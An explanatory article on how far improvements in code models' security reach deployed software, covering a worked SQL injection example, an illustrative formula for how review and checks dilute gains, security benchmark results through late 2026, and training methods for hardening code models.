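# Do safer code models produce safer deployed software once developers are involved?

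## From a model's output to deployed software

Code models are language models that write or edit program code. Developers use them in two main forms. An assistant suggests code, usually a line or a block, and the developer decides what to keep. A coding agent takes on an entire task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and edits files and runs commands with little step-by-step direction. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Both forms have spread quickly. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for traces of coding agents and estimated that between 22% and 29% had adopted one by February 2026. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI tools of all kinds produced 29% of newly submitted code at Google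 in April 2025 and 69% in March 2026, counting only code whose origin the company had recorded.

Code from a model, like code from a person, can contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit, for example to read private data or shut a service down. Researchers measure how often code models write such flaws by giving them fixed sets of coding tasks and checking the output, and model developers have found ways to improve the results. It is less clear how much of that improvement reaches users. Before the code is deployed, it passes through a developer, and usually through a reviewer and some automatic checks as well. Each of these can remove a flaw, let it pass or add a new one.

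### A login function, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a code model for a function that checks a visitor's name and password against a database. The request mentions no attackers. The model returns a function that pastes whatever the visitor types into a command written in SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

```
"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
"' AND password = '" + password + "'"
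```

For an honest visitor this works. A dishonest one can type `anna` as the name and `' OR 'a'='a` as the password, and the database then receives this command:

```
SELECT * FROM users
WHERE name = 'anna' AND password = '' OR 'a'='a'
```

The database evaluates AND before OR, and 'a' equals 'a' in every row, so the command returns the whole table. The function finds matching rows and admits the visitor without a valid password. (The example is simplified: a sound system never stores passwords in readable form.)

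This flaw is called SQL injection, and it is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of security flaw. The latest version lists 956 weaknesses, according to *News & Events* (2026) from MITRE, the organisation that maintains the catalogue. MITRE's *CWE-89* defines SQL injection as building a database command from outside input without neutralising the characters that can change the command's meaning, and demonstrates the same 'a'='a' trick on a different query. Its preferred fix is a parameterized query, in which the program sends the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so that the database can only treat the text as data. The fix takes about one line, yet SQL injection came second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

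The developer now accepts the suggestion, rewrites it or rejects it. The acceptance rate is the share of an assistant's suggestions, or of an agent's changes, that people keep. Robbes and colleagues cite a rate of 22% for CodeCompose, an assistant at Meta, and 44% from an experiment in which developers used early-2025 AI tools. The acceptance rate is a poor measure of security because a developer may reject a suggestion for not fitting the task or for arriving too late, and neither problem applies to the login function. The rate also differs from the share of finished code that a model wrote. CodeCompose had a 22% acceptance rate but wrote 8% of Meta's code.

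A coding agent writes the same login function in what Robbes and colleagues describe as a loop. The software around the model, called the harness, sends it the task. The model's reply may contain requests to use tools, such as opening a file or running the project's tests. The harness carries these out, with the user's permission if the user has required it, and returns the results to the model. The loop repeats until the model's reply indicates that the task is complete. Developers can approve each edit or set the harness to accept everything, in which case nobody may read the login function until the whole change is finished. The feedback inside the loop comes largely from compilers and tests, and a function that accepts correct passwords and rejects wrong ones will pass both, even if it has a security flaw.

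The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, recommends a stricter routine in which the user approves a plan before the agent edits anything, the agent then verifies its work, and only a human sends the result to colleagues. The handbook also describes commands that automatically review changed code for security problems, but advises against making any of them the sole condition for release.

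In open-source projects and in many companies, the change next goes into a pull request. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) describes this as a package that combines the proposed change with its review, discussion, automation and a decision on whether to integrate it. The best older evidence on whether a human reviewer would notice the login flaw is an experiment with human-written code. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, 105 of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review a change with a planted vulnerability, without telling them that the study concerned security. Of the 80 people whose change contained an SQL injection, 52 found it. The other 66 reviewed a program that let users gain by entering a negative number where only a positive one made sense, and 14 found that flaw. Both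 flaws come from input that the program never validates, but SQL injection is a standard textbook example. Braz and colleagues then told those who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and another 13 people found the injection and another 7 the negative number. The login flaw is therefore of a kind that reviewers catch comparatively well, although about a third of those shown an SQL injection missed it before the warning.

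Automatic checks run alongside the human review, usually through continuous integration. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) explains that this system builds the program, runs its tests and applies static analysis (automatic inspection of code for flaws without running it) whenever someone submits a change. The login function builds successfully, and it passes the tests unless one of them tries an attack. Static analysis is the most likely check to catch the flaw, because a database command built from a visitor's text is an easy pattern to recognise, but the project must have switched on the relevant rule and someone must act on the warning. All the checks should succeed before a change is merged into the main code, but developers can merge without waiting for that, and the paper aims to count how often they do.

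The catch rate is the share of vulnerabilities that people and tools find and remove before deployment. It depends partly on whether people overtrust the assistant, meaning they rely on its output more than its quality warrants. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites earlier work in which developers skipped critical review of generated code and rated it more secure than human-written code, contrary to the evidence. A developer who overtrusts the login function accepts it without reading the query, and a reviewer who makes the same mistake approves it.

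If the function gets through, the company releases it with the flaw. The flaw may then receive a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public register of vulnerabilities found in released software. A CVE number identifies one occurrence of a flaw in one product, whereas a CWE number identifies a type of flaw. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, the identifiers let different parties know they mean the same vulnerability. *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page from the US standards institute NIST, adds that the register ties each vulnerability to particular versions of the code. A real counterpart of the login example is CVE-2025-60307, which CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* records as a critical CWE-89 flaw in a program called Computer Laboratory System, where a visitor can get past the login page by typing a "universal password". GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*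 counts 27,427 recorded vulnerabilities of that type. The register holds only vulnerabilities that someone has found and reported. If the company in the example wrote its login page for its own website, the flaw might never receive a number.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that AI-written code has become safer can mean that models write fewer flaws. Evidence for that comes from tests of models alone, such as the ranking topped by Claude and GPT-6 and covered in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026). No developer takes part in these tests, and nobody ships the code.

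A "safer" model could also mean one that helps developers finish with fewer flaws in their code. Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, insists on separating this from claims about the model's output, because developers edit, reject and rewrite suggestions, and many suggested bugs never enter the final program. Grading the output therefore cannot show whether developers finish with fewer flaws. That requires a study in which people write real code for a task where security matters, with a control group. Such studies have reached conflicting results, as Egli and Balebako (2026) observe in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*.

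Users care whether the software they depend on contains fewer flaws, and a good result for individual developers does not guarantee that. Review and automatic checks come after the developer has finished, and they may already have been removing the flaws that a better model avoids. The amount of code may also change, and an application with fewer flaws per function but many more functions can contain more flaws than before.

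At Google, the comparison between AI-generated and human-written code changed from one stage of development to the next. Tran and colleagues followed code from the moment of writing into production. AI-generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones, and drew 1.92 times as many review comments that the author had to resolve before submission. After submission, however, Google reverted them slightly less often, at about 0.9 times the human rate. None of these figures measures security, and Google would have no reason to revert a change because of a login flaw that nobody had noticed. The comparison is also observational, so the AI-generated changes may have involved different kinds of work. Still, it supports the view that a result from one stage cannot stand in for a result from another. Tran and colleagues note that most earlier studies stop before the code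 reaches review.

### An illustrative formula

A little arithmetic helps to show how the claims connect. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers and estimates nothing. Take a piece of code that matters for security, such as the login function, and let P be the chance that it ships with a vulnerability. Then

P = (1 − c)[s·m + (1 − s)·h]

Here m is the model's flaw rate, the chance that a piece of security-relevant code is flawed when the model writes it, and h is the same chance when the developer writes it unaided. The model writes a share s of the security-relevant code, and c is the catch rate. The square bracket gives the average flaw rate before any checking, and multiplying it by (1 − c) gives the rate of flaws that checking misses.

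Suppose the model and the developer are equally likely to introduce flaws (m = h = 0.4), each writes half the code, and checking catches 30% of flaws. The bracket is then 0.4, and P is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%. If a new model halves m to 0.2, the bracket falls to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, and P falls to 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. Halving the model's flaw rate therefore reduces the flaw rate of the shipped code by a quarter.

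Pass-through is the share of a reduction in the model's flaws that remains in the deployed software. In this example a cut of 50% in the model's flaw rate becomes a cut of 25% in the deployed rate, so pass-through is one half. As long as s, h and c stay fixed, it equals

s·m / [s·m + (1 − s)·h]

with m at its old value. This is the fraction of flaws, before checking, that came from the model in the first place. The developer's own flaws are out of a better model's reach, and they account for a growing share of the total as the model improves. Halving m again, to 0.1, brings P only to 17.5%, a cut of a sixth. A flawless model would leave it at 14%.

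| Case | m | s | c | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 28% |
| Model's flaw rate halved | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 21% |
| Halved, and checking grows lax | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 28% |
| Flawless model | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 14% |
| Old model, better checking | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 21% |
| Halved, all code from the model, no checking | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 20% |

*All values are invented; h is 0.4 throughout.*

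Pass-through depends heavily on the share s, and equals s when m and h start out equal. If Google's proportions held for security-relevant code, which nobody has shown, halving m would have reduced P by about a seventh at the start of the period that Tran and colleagues studied and by about a third at the end. The extreme case is vibe coding, in which someone builds software by describing it to a coding agent and reads little or none of the code. There s is close to 1, c may be close to 0, and P is close to m, so nearly all of any improvement in the model reaches the deployed software, along with nearly all of the flaws the model still writes.

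Less careful review could also erase the gain. With the improved model, P returns to 28% if the catch rate falls from 30% to about 7%, as it might if people came to believe that code no longer needed careful reading. That is a steep fall, and it has to apply to all the code, including the developer's own. If people catch none of the model's flaws but still catch 30% of the developer's, P rises only to 24%. So on these numbers, overtrusting the model's code alone could undo at most three of the seven percentage points gained. The table also shows that raising the catch rate from 30% to 47.5% with the old model would have lowered P as much as halving the model's flaw rate.

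Developers can cancel out the gain from a safer model by writing more code with it, even if they are as careful as before. At the old rate, 100 pieces of security-relevant code contain 28 flawed ones, while at the new rate it takes 133 pieces to reach that number. If the better model leads a team to write a third more such code, an attacker has as many flawed pieces to exploit as before, even though each piece is safer on average.

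### What the formula leaves out

The value of m depends on more than the model, although the formula treats it as a fixed property of the model. Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and found that quality varied with the model, the wording of the request, the task, the programming language and the way people worked with the tool. Fourteen of the studies examined the request, and in one of them, adding security-specific wording reduced the weaknesses in generated Python code. If the developer in the login example had asked for a function that resists SQL injection, m for that piece might have been much lower with the same model. The task may matter more than the choice of model. Egli and Balebako gave 13 exercises to five OpenAI models, 60 times each, and the security errors clustered by exercise more than by model,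 though they found too few errors to be confident of the pattern. A flaw rate measured on one set of tasks can therefore be a poor guide to the rate on the tasks developers request.

The formula also relies on the assumption that the suggestions developers keep are as flawed as the ones they reject. The kept code will be more secure than the model's raw output if developers recognise and reject insecure suggestions, but less secure if they prefer short, simple code that omits a safeguard. The formula also doesn't account for the many pieces of code written partly by the model and partly by a developer, who may correct half of a suggestion or break it.

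A single catch rate is also misleading because reviewers find some flaws much more easily than others, so pass-through depends on which flaws a model stops writing. In the study by Braz and colleagues, reviewers found a planted SQL injection 65% of the time and a planted negative-number flaw 21% of the time. If 100 flaws, half of each kind, went through review at those rates, about 57 would survive, and some 40 of those would be negative-number flaws. A model that stopped writing SQL injections would halve the flaws entering review but reduce those surviving it by only 31%, since reviewers were already catching most of the injections. A model that stopped writing negative-number flaws instead would have the same number of flaws in its output, but would reduce those surviving review by 69%.

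Flaws also differ in how much harm they do. P gives equal weight to a login page that lets anyone in and a minor leak on a page that three employees use. It also doesn't account for how long a flaw stays in service, which affects how many people it can hurt. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) studied the 1,000 leading GitHub repositories and more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. It found that defects introduced by AI persist longer and spread to more files and repositories where human review is shallow.

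## What security benchmarks measure and how scores have moved

Researchers can measure the model's flaw rate, m in the formula, without recruiting developers, by testing the model on fixed sets of coding tasks called security benchmarks. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), an early and much-cited study, Pearce and colleagues had the assistant GitHub Copilot write 1,689 programs and found about 40% of them vulnerable. As of late 2026, the change since then varies greatly by benchmark. In one series the average model is hardly safer than models were two years earlier, while on another benchmark the best score roughly tripled in under a year.

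### From flaw type to verdict

Benchmark designers start by choosing which types of flaw to test. Pearce and colleagues chose theirs from MITRE's Top 25 and built C and Python scenarios for Copilot to complete, according to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026). Each scenario gave Copilot an opportunity to write a particular flaw. The 40% figure therefore applies to those scenarios and not to everything Copilot wrote, since most code never handles a password or a database query.

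The researchers then write a prompt for each task, usually describing what the code should do without mentioning security, to test whether the model adds protection without being asked. Morkonda and colleagues gave 81 prompts derived from the Copilot scenarios to seven tools of the Claude 3 and GPT-4o generation. One prompt is for a page that redirects visitors to another address if that address matches a given domain, and it doesn't mention validating the address. Other prompts include security hints. For example, all those about stored credentials mention hashing the password.

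Egli and Balebako describe three common ways to decide whether a model's code is vulnerable: experts read it, a second language model judges it, or a static analysis tool scans it. Expert reading is slow and requires checking that the readers agree, and a judging model can make errors. Static analysis is fast and repeatable, but it misses flaws its rules don't describe. When Morkonda and colleagues used CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, it found no instances of six of their 12 flaw types, including SQL injection. They used GPT-4o to look for those six instead, although it was also one of the seven tools they were testing.

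Several newer benchmarks run the code and attack it. A successful attack, or exploit, proves that the flaw is real, but code that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to another. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) automatically generated new exploits for the 28 applications in *BaxBench* (2025), a benchmark whose original exploits came from human experts. With the new exploits, more than twice as many of the same working solutions were marked insecure. The paper's own manual audit of all 71 new security tests found only one unsound.

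Tests can also reject secure code. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) describes a test for a flaw in Jinja, a Python library for web templates. The test accepts a solution only if its error message contains the words "Spaces are not allowed". One coding agent's solution blocked the attack and arguably gave better protection than the official fix, but it failed the test because its error message was worded differently.

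### Three sample tasks

In the oldest kind of task, the model writes a single function or file. In one prompt, Morkonda and colleagues asked for a function that takes an image name from the web address, opens the file of that name in a folder called `images` and sends it to the visitor. Google's Gemini wrote a function that used the name unchanged, so a visitor who enters `../../etc/passwd` receives a system file from outside the folder, a flaw known as path traversal. IBM's watsonx used a library function that blocks access to files outside the folder, and CodeQL raised no path-traversal warning.

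CWEval, another benchmark, has tasks of similar size, with solutions of about 10 lines, according to *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It covers 31 flaw types and also tests whether the code works. Without that second test, a model could score well by writing functions that do nothing.

BaxBench tasks are larger, each requiring a complete backend, the part of an application that runs on the server. The 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each in 14 programming frameworks. One application is a calculator that evaluates arithmetic expressions from visitors. The quickest solution in Python is to pass the visitor's text to `eval`, a built-in function that runs whatever code it receives. The calculator then gives the right answers but lets any visitor run commands on the server.

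SusVibes, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, tests coding agents inside real projects. Each task starts from a version of an open-source Python project before a vulnerability was repaired. One AI agent deletes the vulnerable feature, and a second writes a request for that feature without mentioning the flaw. The agent under test must then build it. Zhao and colleagues run the project's own functional tests on the result, along with hidden security tests based on those that accompanied the original repair. They keep a task only if the old vulnerable code passes the functional tests and fails the security tests, and the repaired code passes both.

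The benchmark has 186 tasks covering 79 CWE types. Its projects average 236,000 lines of code, and its solutions average 175 lines. SecureAgentBench also uses whole projects, but its solutions are about 43 lines long and it covers 11 flaw types.

One SusVibes task comes from Django, a widely used web framework, and involves a function that checks a visitor's password against the stored one. If there is no usable password to check, the secure version runs a dummy check that takes about as long as a real one. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a version that skipped the dummy check and returned immediately. The function still accepts correct passwords and rejects wrong ones, but an attacker who times the responses can work out which usernames exist. Few reviewers would find this as easily as the SQL injection in the login example, because the flaw is a missing step and no line looks suspicious.

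### Where scores stood in late 2026

Scores have moved least in the test series covered by Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). Veracode sells code scanning and judges the models' output with its own scanner. The test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four flaw types and four programming languages. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment describing it, with no instruction about security. On average, the models passed 55% of the time. The pass rate has stayed between 45% and 55% since 2023, while the share of output that is syntactically valid has risen from about 50% to more than 95%. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 models averaged 56% in Veracode's next round, published in July, compared with 55% in the first of Veracode's four snapshots.

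The best models score above that average. *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate* (Watson, 2025) reports a 72% pass rate for GPT-5 Mini, and Veracode reports 70% to 72% for GPT-5 models that reason at length before answering.

BaxBench scores have probably risen, though the recent evidence is thin. In 2025, OpenAI's o1 produced a working backend in 60% of tasks, and no model produced a secure, working one in more than 35%. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports an October 2026 run on the 28 applications in a single Python framework, without any reminder about security. Of the 28 backends, 26 (93%) worked and 17 (61%) also withstood every exploit. With so few tasks, the margin of error on the 61% figure is around 17 percentage points either way. The 2025 scores also covered all 14 frameworks, some of which may be harder.

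The most detailed recent scores come from Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents and regularly runs SusVibes on new models. It uses an earlier version of the benchmark with 200 tasks and excludes 21 whose security tests are too strict, as in the Jinja example. It also discounts solutions it judges the model copied from the published fix. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (September 2026), Compagna reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 wrote working code in 87.2% of tasks and code that was both working and secure in 37.4%. Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026) gives 82.1% and 34.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, up from 67.6% and 20.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness.

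Endor Labs has tested nine Anthropic models in the same harness, Claude Code, so scores can be tracked across a single line of models. The table begins with a test from February 2026 and combines the September scores with those in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*.

| Model | Works | Works and secure | Secure share of working code | Works but vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% | 39.2% |
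| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.8% | 12.3% | 18% | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% | 59.2% |
| Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% | 41.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% | 49.8% |

*The last two columns follow from the first two. The version of Claude Code varied between tests.*

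From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, the models became much better at writing working code, but the share of that code that was secure stayed between 12% and 18%. It rose to more than 40% with the later models.

The last column matters more for deployment, since people mostly ship code that works. Someone who shipped everything that passed the functional tests would release a vulnerability in about 50 of 100 such tasks with Fable 5.1, compared with 39 with Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4's number is lower because it often failed to produce working code, even though the working code it did produce was far more likely to be vulnerable. If a developer kept asking Sonnet 4 until the code worked, those failures would no longer keep vulnerable code from being shipped.

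One of the tasks that only Fable 5.1 solved securely comes from Home Assistant, a home-automation program whose original code let anyone on the network read its error log. The agent read the project for 38 turns before its first edit and found that files served in the obvious way skip the login check, so it wrote a page that requires a login. Nothing in the request indicated this problem, and the relevant code was in other files.

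Small differences between these scores mean little. Compagna puts the uncertainty of a single run at two to three points. The two September posts report secure rates of 37.4% and 36.9% for Fable 5.1, and two Endor Labs publications report 17.3% and 21.8% for GPT-5.4 in the same harness. The order of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 could easily be due to chance, but a rise from 6% to 37% is too large for that. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code is unsafe, which makes the improvement it reports more credible.

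### Why the benchmarks disagree

Veracode and SusVibes disagree partly because they tested different models. Veracode's headline figure is an average over more than a hundred models, which can stay flat while the best ones improve. The two tests agree fairly well on the models they share. Veracode found Claude 4.5 and 4.6 no safer than earlier Claude models, and the secure share of working code in the table also changes little up to Opus 4.6. Most of the rise on SusVibes came with models newer than those in Veracode's spring round.

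The mix of flaws also holds Veracode's average down. Models passed 82% of the SQL injection tasks and 86% of those on weak encryption. They passed only 15% of the tasks on cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text runs as a script in other people's browsers, and 13% on log injection, in which a visitor's text forges entries in a program's log. A model that never wrote another SQL injection or chose another weak cipher, but stayed at those rates on the other two, would score 57%. (The four published rates average 49%, not 55%, although each flaw type has the same number of tasks, so the breakdown and the headline presumably cover different sets of results.)

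Veracode attributes the low scores to models' difficulty in following data through a program. The test format may also contribute, because a model completing one function cannot see the code elsewhere that often determines whether a visitor's text is dangerous. For example, a web template might neutralise the text before display, so some of the failures may be harmless in a real application.

A combined score can also rise without any change in how safely a model codes. In one of the harnesses that Zhao and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced working code on 18.3% of tasks and code that was both working and secure on 6.5%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 37.1% and 12.9%. Both rates roughly doubled, so the secure share of working code stayed at about 35%. The newer model may have been solving harder tasks, though. On tasks that both models solved, its code was about 1.3 times as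 likely to be secure as its predecessor's in that harness, but less likely to be secure in the other two.

Benchmarks also differ in their instructions and harnesses. Veracode's prompts never mention security, whereas Endor Labs tells the agent to follow security best practices without revealing that the missing code is security-critical. Even with the same instructions, changing the harness can affect the result as much as changing the model. In Endor Labs' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 had a secure rate of 14.5% in the Claude Code harness and 20.7% in the Cursor harness, a gap as large as the one between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in the table. GPT-5.5 had similar secure rates in OpenAI's Codex (22.4%) and Cursor (24.0%), but its functional rate was 62.6% in Codex and 84.9% in Cursor.

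Some flaws don't fit a general catalogue because they break the rules of a particular application, so a model could do well on Veracode's four flaw types and still produce them. A specification may say that users can cancel bookings but not whether they can cancel each other's, or it may include administrators without forbidding the removal of the last one. In *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent with GPT-5.3-Codex built a booking service for tennis courts. Without explicit security requirements, the agent's service typically failed 50 of 221 hidden tests, which covered ordinary behaviour as well as rules of this kind.

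### Comparisons with human programmers

None of these scores measures whether models write more flaws than people do (m compared with h in the formula). Researchers have compared code from both, without involving anyone who used an assistant. Egli and Balebako reviewed several such comparisons and found that they contradict one another, partly because the models and people rarely had the same task. Cotroneo and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java, but they prompted the models with descriptions and function headers taken from the finished human code. Licorish and colleagues gave the same 72 tasks to models and people, but only one programmer wrote the human solutions. Morkonda and colleagues cite a comparison by Asare and colleagues in which models performed about as well as human developers overall, with small differences between flaw types.

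Every SusVibes task comes from a feature that a human programmer first wrote with a vulnerability, so the original programmers would have scored zero. A secure rate of 37% should therefore not be compared with a human score of 100%. It is also weak evidence about m in ordinary work, because Zhao and colleagues selected features that had already led to a vulnerability.

### The missing developer

All of these benchmarks score the model's first finished answer. A SusVibes agent can run its code and revise it before finishing, but nobody reads the result, edits it, rejects it or asks for another version. Zhao and colleagues score a single attempt because they think vibe coders want working code straight away. That is a reasonable model of vibe coding, and the benchmark's flaw rate is closest to the rate in deployed software when the software is vibe coded and the tasks are similar. A single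 attempt is a worse model of work by a developer who would recognise `eval` in the calculator and replace it, or who would ask for a simpler login page and lose a safeguard.

The requests in benchmarks are also artificial. Researchers or their software write each request once, in full sentences, and give every model the same one. Developers write their own, often over several turns, and they may change what they ask for once a model becomes more capable, which a fixed set of tasks cannot capture.

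Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, calculates for Endor Labs that Fable 5.1 produced each verified secure solution for about $10, but that human review of the whole run would cost roughly $7,800. The reviewer has to read every solution because the secure ones look much like the rest. The benchmark uses hidden security tests to identify the secure solutions, but a developer building a new feature has no such tests.

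## Methods that make models write safer code

Researchers have tried to lower the model's flaw rate at every stage of writing code. *SoK*, a survey by Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), sorts the published methods by when they act. Some add security guidance to the request before the model starts. Others retrain the model, restrict its choices while it writes, or check a draft and send it back for repair. A hardened model is one that has been retrained or restricted in its choices so that it writes fewer vulnerabilities. Restricting a model's choices requires access to its internals, which companies such as OpenAI don't give their customers. Customers can retrain some commercial models through the provider's platform. Without retraining, they can still change the request, the feedback and the harness.

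### Training on pairs of secure and insecure code

SVEN, an early hardening method from *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023), leaves the model itself unchanged. It trains a prefix, a short sequence of numbers that the model processes before the developer's request. The training data are about 1,600 programs from security repairs on GitHub, one from before each repair and one from after. In one pair, the repair adds a single call to a function that neutralises scripts in a user's text. Training adjusts the prefix until the model favours the repaired version of the lines that the repair changed, since only those matter for security, and penalises the prefix for moving the model away from its original predictions on all other lines.

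With the prefix, the CodeGen model wrote secure code 92.3% of the time, up from 59.1%. A second prefix, trained towards the insecure versions, lowered the rate to 36.8%. CodeGen did about as well as before on HumanEval, a benchmark of ordinary programming tasks.

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) presents SafeCoder, which changes the model itself by adding security examples to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Each example has a request, a secure program and an insecure one. In one example, both programs generate an RSA encryption key, but the secure program's key is 2,048 bits long and the insecure program's is only 1,024.

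Models write code in small pieces called tokens, and SafeCoder's security training applies only to the tokens that differ between the two programs. If the model gives such a token probability p, the penalty is

−log p for a token in the secure program, and −log(1 − p) for one in the insecure program.

For example, a model that gives the insecure key length a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 2.3 (using natural logarithms), compared with about 0.1 at a probability of 0.1. Training reduces the total penalty, so the model becomes less likely to write the short key and more likely to write the long one. Across six models and 60 test scenarios, the share of code that was secure rose from roughly 60% to 90%, with little loss on general benchmarks.

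### Safer because it does less

Both studies measured security on one set of tasks and function on another, so neither shows how many of the secure programs worked. For example, a login function that rejects every user would count as secure because it has no SQL injection vulnerability.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, found that hardened models can produce code that passes security checks but does nothing. They asked DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for a function that creates a list of files with a random number in each. The original model's function passed every functional test but had a path-traversal flaw. After hardening, the model's code passed every security check but contained only the library imports and the line that names the function.

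Dai and colleagues applied four methods to a range of models, then ran functional tests and three scanners on the same code. SVEN turned 47% of DeepSeek-Coder's working but vulnerable programs into programs that raised no warnings but no longer worked. The researchers read those 69 programs and found that in three quarters of them the model had left out the vulnerable code. Some of the others were junk, such as the word "task" repeated. SafeCoder broke fewer programs (14%), but most of those were also missing the vulnerable code.

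A security score can be misleading when it is measured separately from whether the code works. PromSec, for example, rewrites the request until a scanner finds nothing wrong. With GPT-3.5, it raised the security score from one scanner from 75% to 85%, but the share of programs that passed all their functional tests fell from 51% to 32%. The share that both worked and passed all three scanners fell from 32% to 24%.

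*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) counts a program as a success only if it passes its functional tests and has no detected vulnerability, so an empty function fails. In the paper's tests, SVEN's security rate was 71.9%, about 18 percentage points above the original model's, but only 29.1% of SVEN's programs were both secure and correct, a gain of 3 points.

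A joint score can also rise when more of the code works, as it did for Gemini in the SusVibes tests, so the share of working code that is secure matches m in the formula more closely.

The choice of scanner matters too. Both SVEN and SafeCoder relied on CodeQL to judge security, but Dai and colleagues found 21 vulnerabilities by hand in a sample of SVEN-hardened code where CodeQL had flagged two. The models in their study were small and old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the objection applies to any security score that ignores whether the code works.

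### Restricting what the model can write

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate decoding procedure picks one. Constrained decoding changes that procedure so that the finished program must contain certain text, such as a check that an index lies inside an array or the name of a safe library function. Fu and colleagues applied it to CodeGen, the model SVEN had hardened, and got a joint score of 51.3%, compared with 36.3% for SVEN. Constrained decoding needed no training data.

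But someone has to write the constraints, and must know in advance which flaw the task is likely to produce. Dai and colleagues chose constraints by scanning the original model's code for flaws, an advantage developers wouldn't have when making a request. Even with this advantage, the method improved the joint score for some models and lowered it for others on one of their two benchmarks.

Patir and colleagues point out that constrained decoding covers only flaws that a rule about tokens can describe. Such a rule can easily require a particular function name, but it can't easily enforce "only the person who made a booking may cancel it", because that requirement has no fixed wording in code. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) adds that protection applied during generation takes extra computation every time the model writes something, whereas a retrained model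 runs as before.

### Training a model to reason about security

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one such model, QwQ 32B, is asked for a function that greets a user by name on a web page. By default, the model inserts the name unchanged, which allows cross-site scripting. When the request also asks for secure code, the model's reasoning mentions security, but the code only strips spaces from the name, so the flaw remains.

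Wang and colleagues trained models to consider likely security flaws without being asked. They took a general set of programming exercises and had a language model pick out 1,327 whose solutions could be vulnerable. A second model, DeepSeek R1, solved each exercise under detailed instructions to list the CWE types that might apply, draft working code, and revise it against the list. The researchers then trained the target model to produce the same reasoning and code from the exercise alone. After this training, QwQ 32B neutralises the user's name in the greeting. Training a model of this size cost less than $100.

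After training, the share of QwQ 32B's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 48.2% to 62.2% on CWEval, and from about 18% to 22% on the larger BaxBench tasks. Across the four models tested, the secure share of working code on BaxBench rose by 23 points, but the share of all programs that both worked and were secure rose by only 2.3 points, either because few of the backends worked or because fewer worked after training. Performance on ordinary programming tasks changed by between −6.8% and +2%. The gain is therefore real when function and security are scored together, but it is much smaller on whole applications than on single functions. Training on injection flaws alone also improved results on memory errors, which suggests that the models learned more than a list of fixes.

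Later methods train models to work on whole projects. *AuraForge* (2026) turns repairs of real vulnerabilities into 679 tasks for coding agents, with tests that attack the agent's code. It reports that training on these tasks improves both function and security. *SecureVibe* (2026) describes a training method for agents that combines worked examples of security tasks with rewards for good outcomes.

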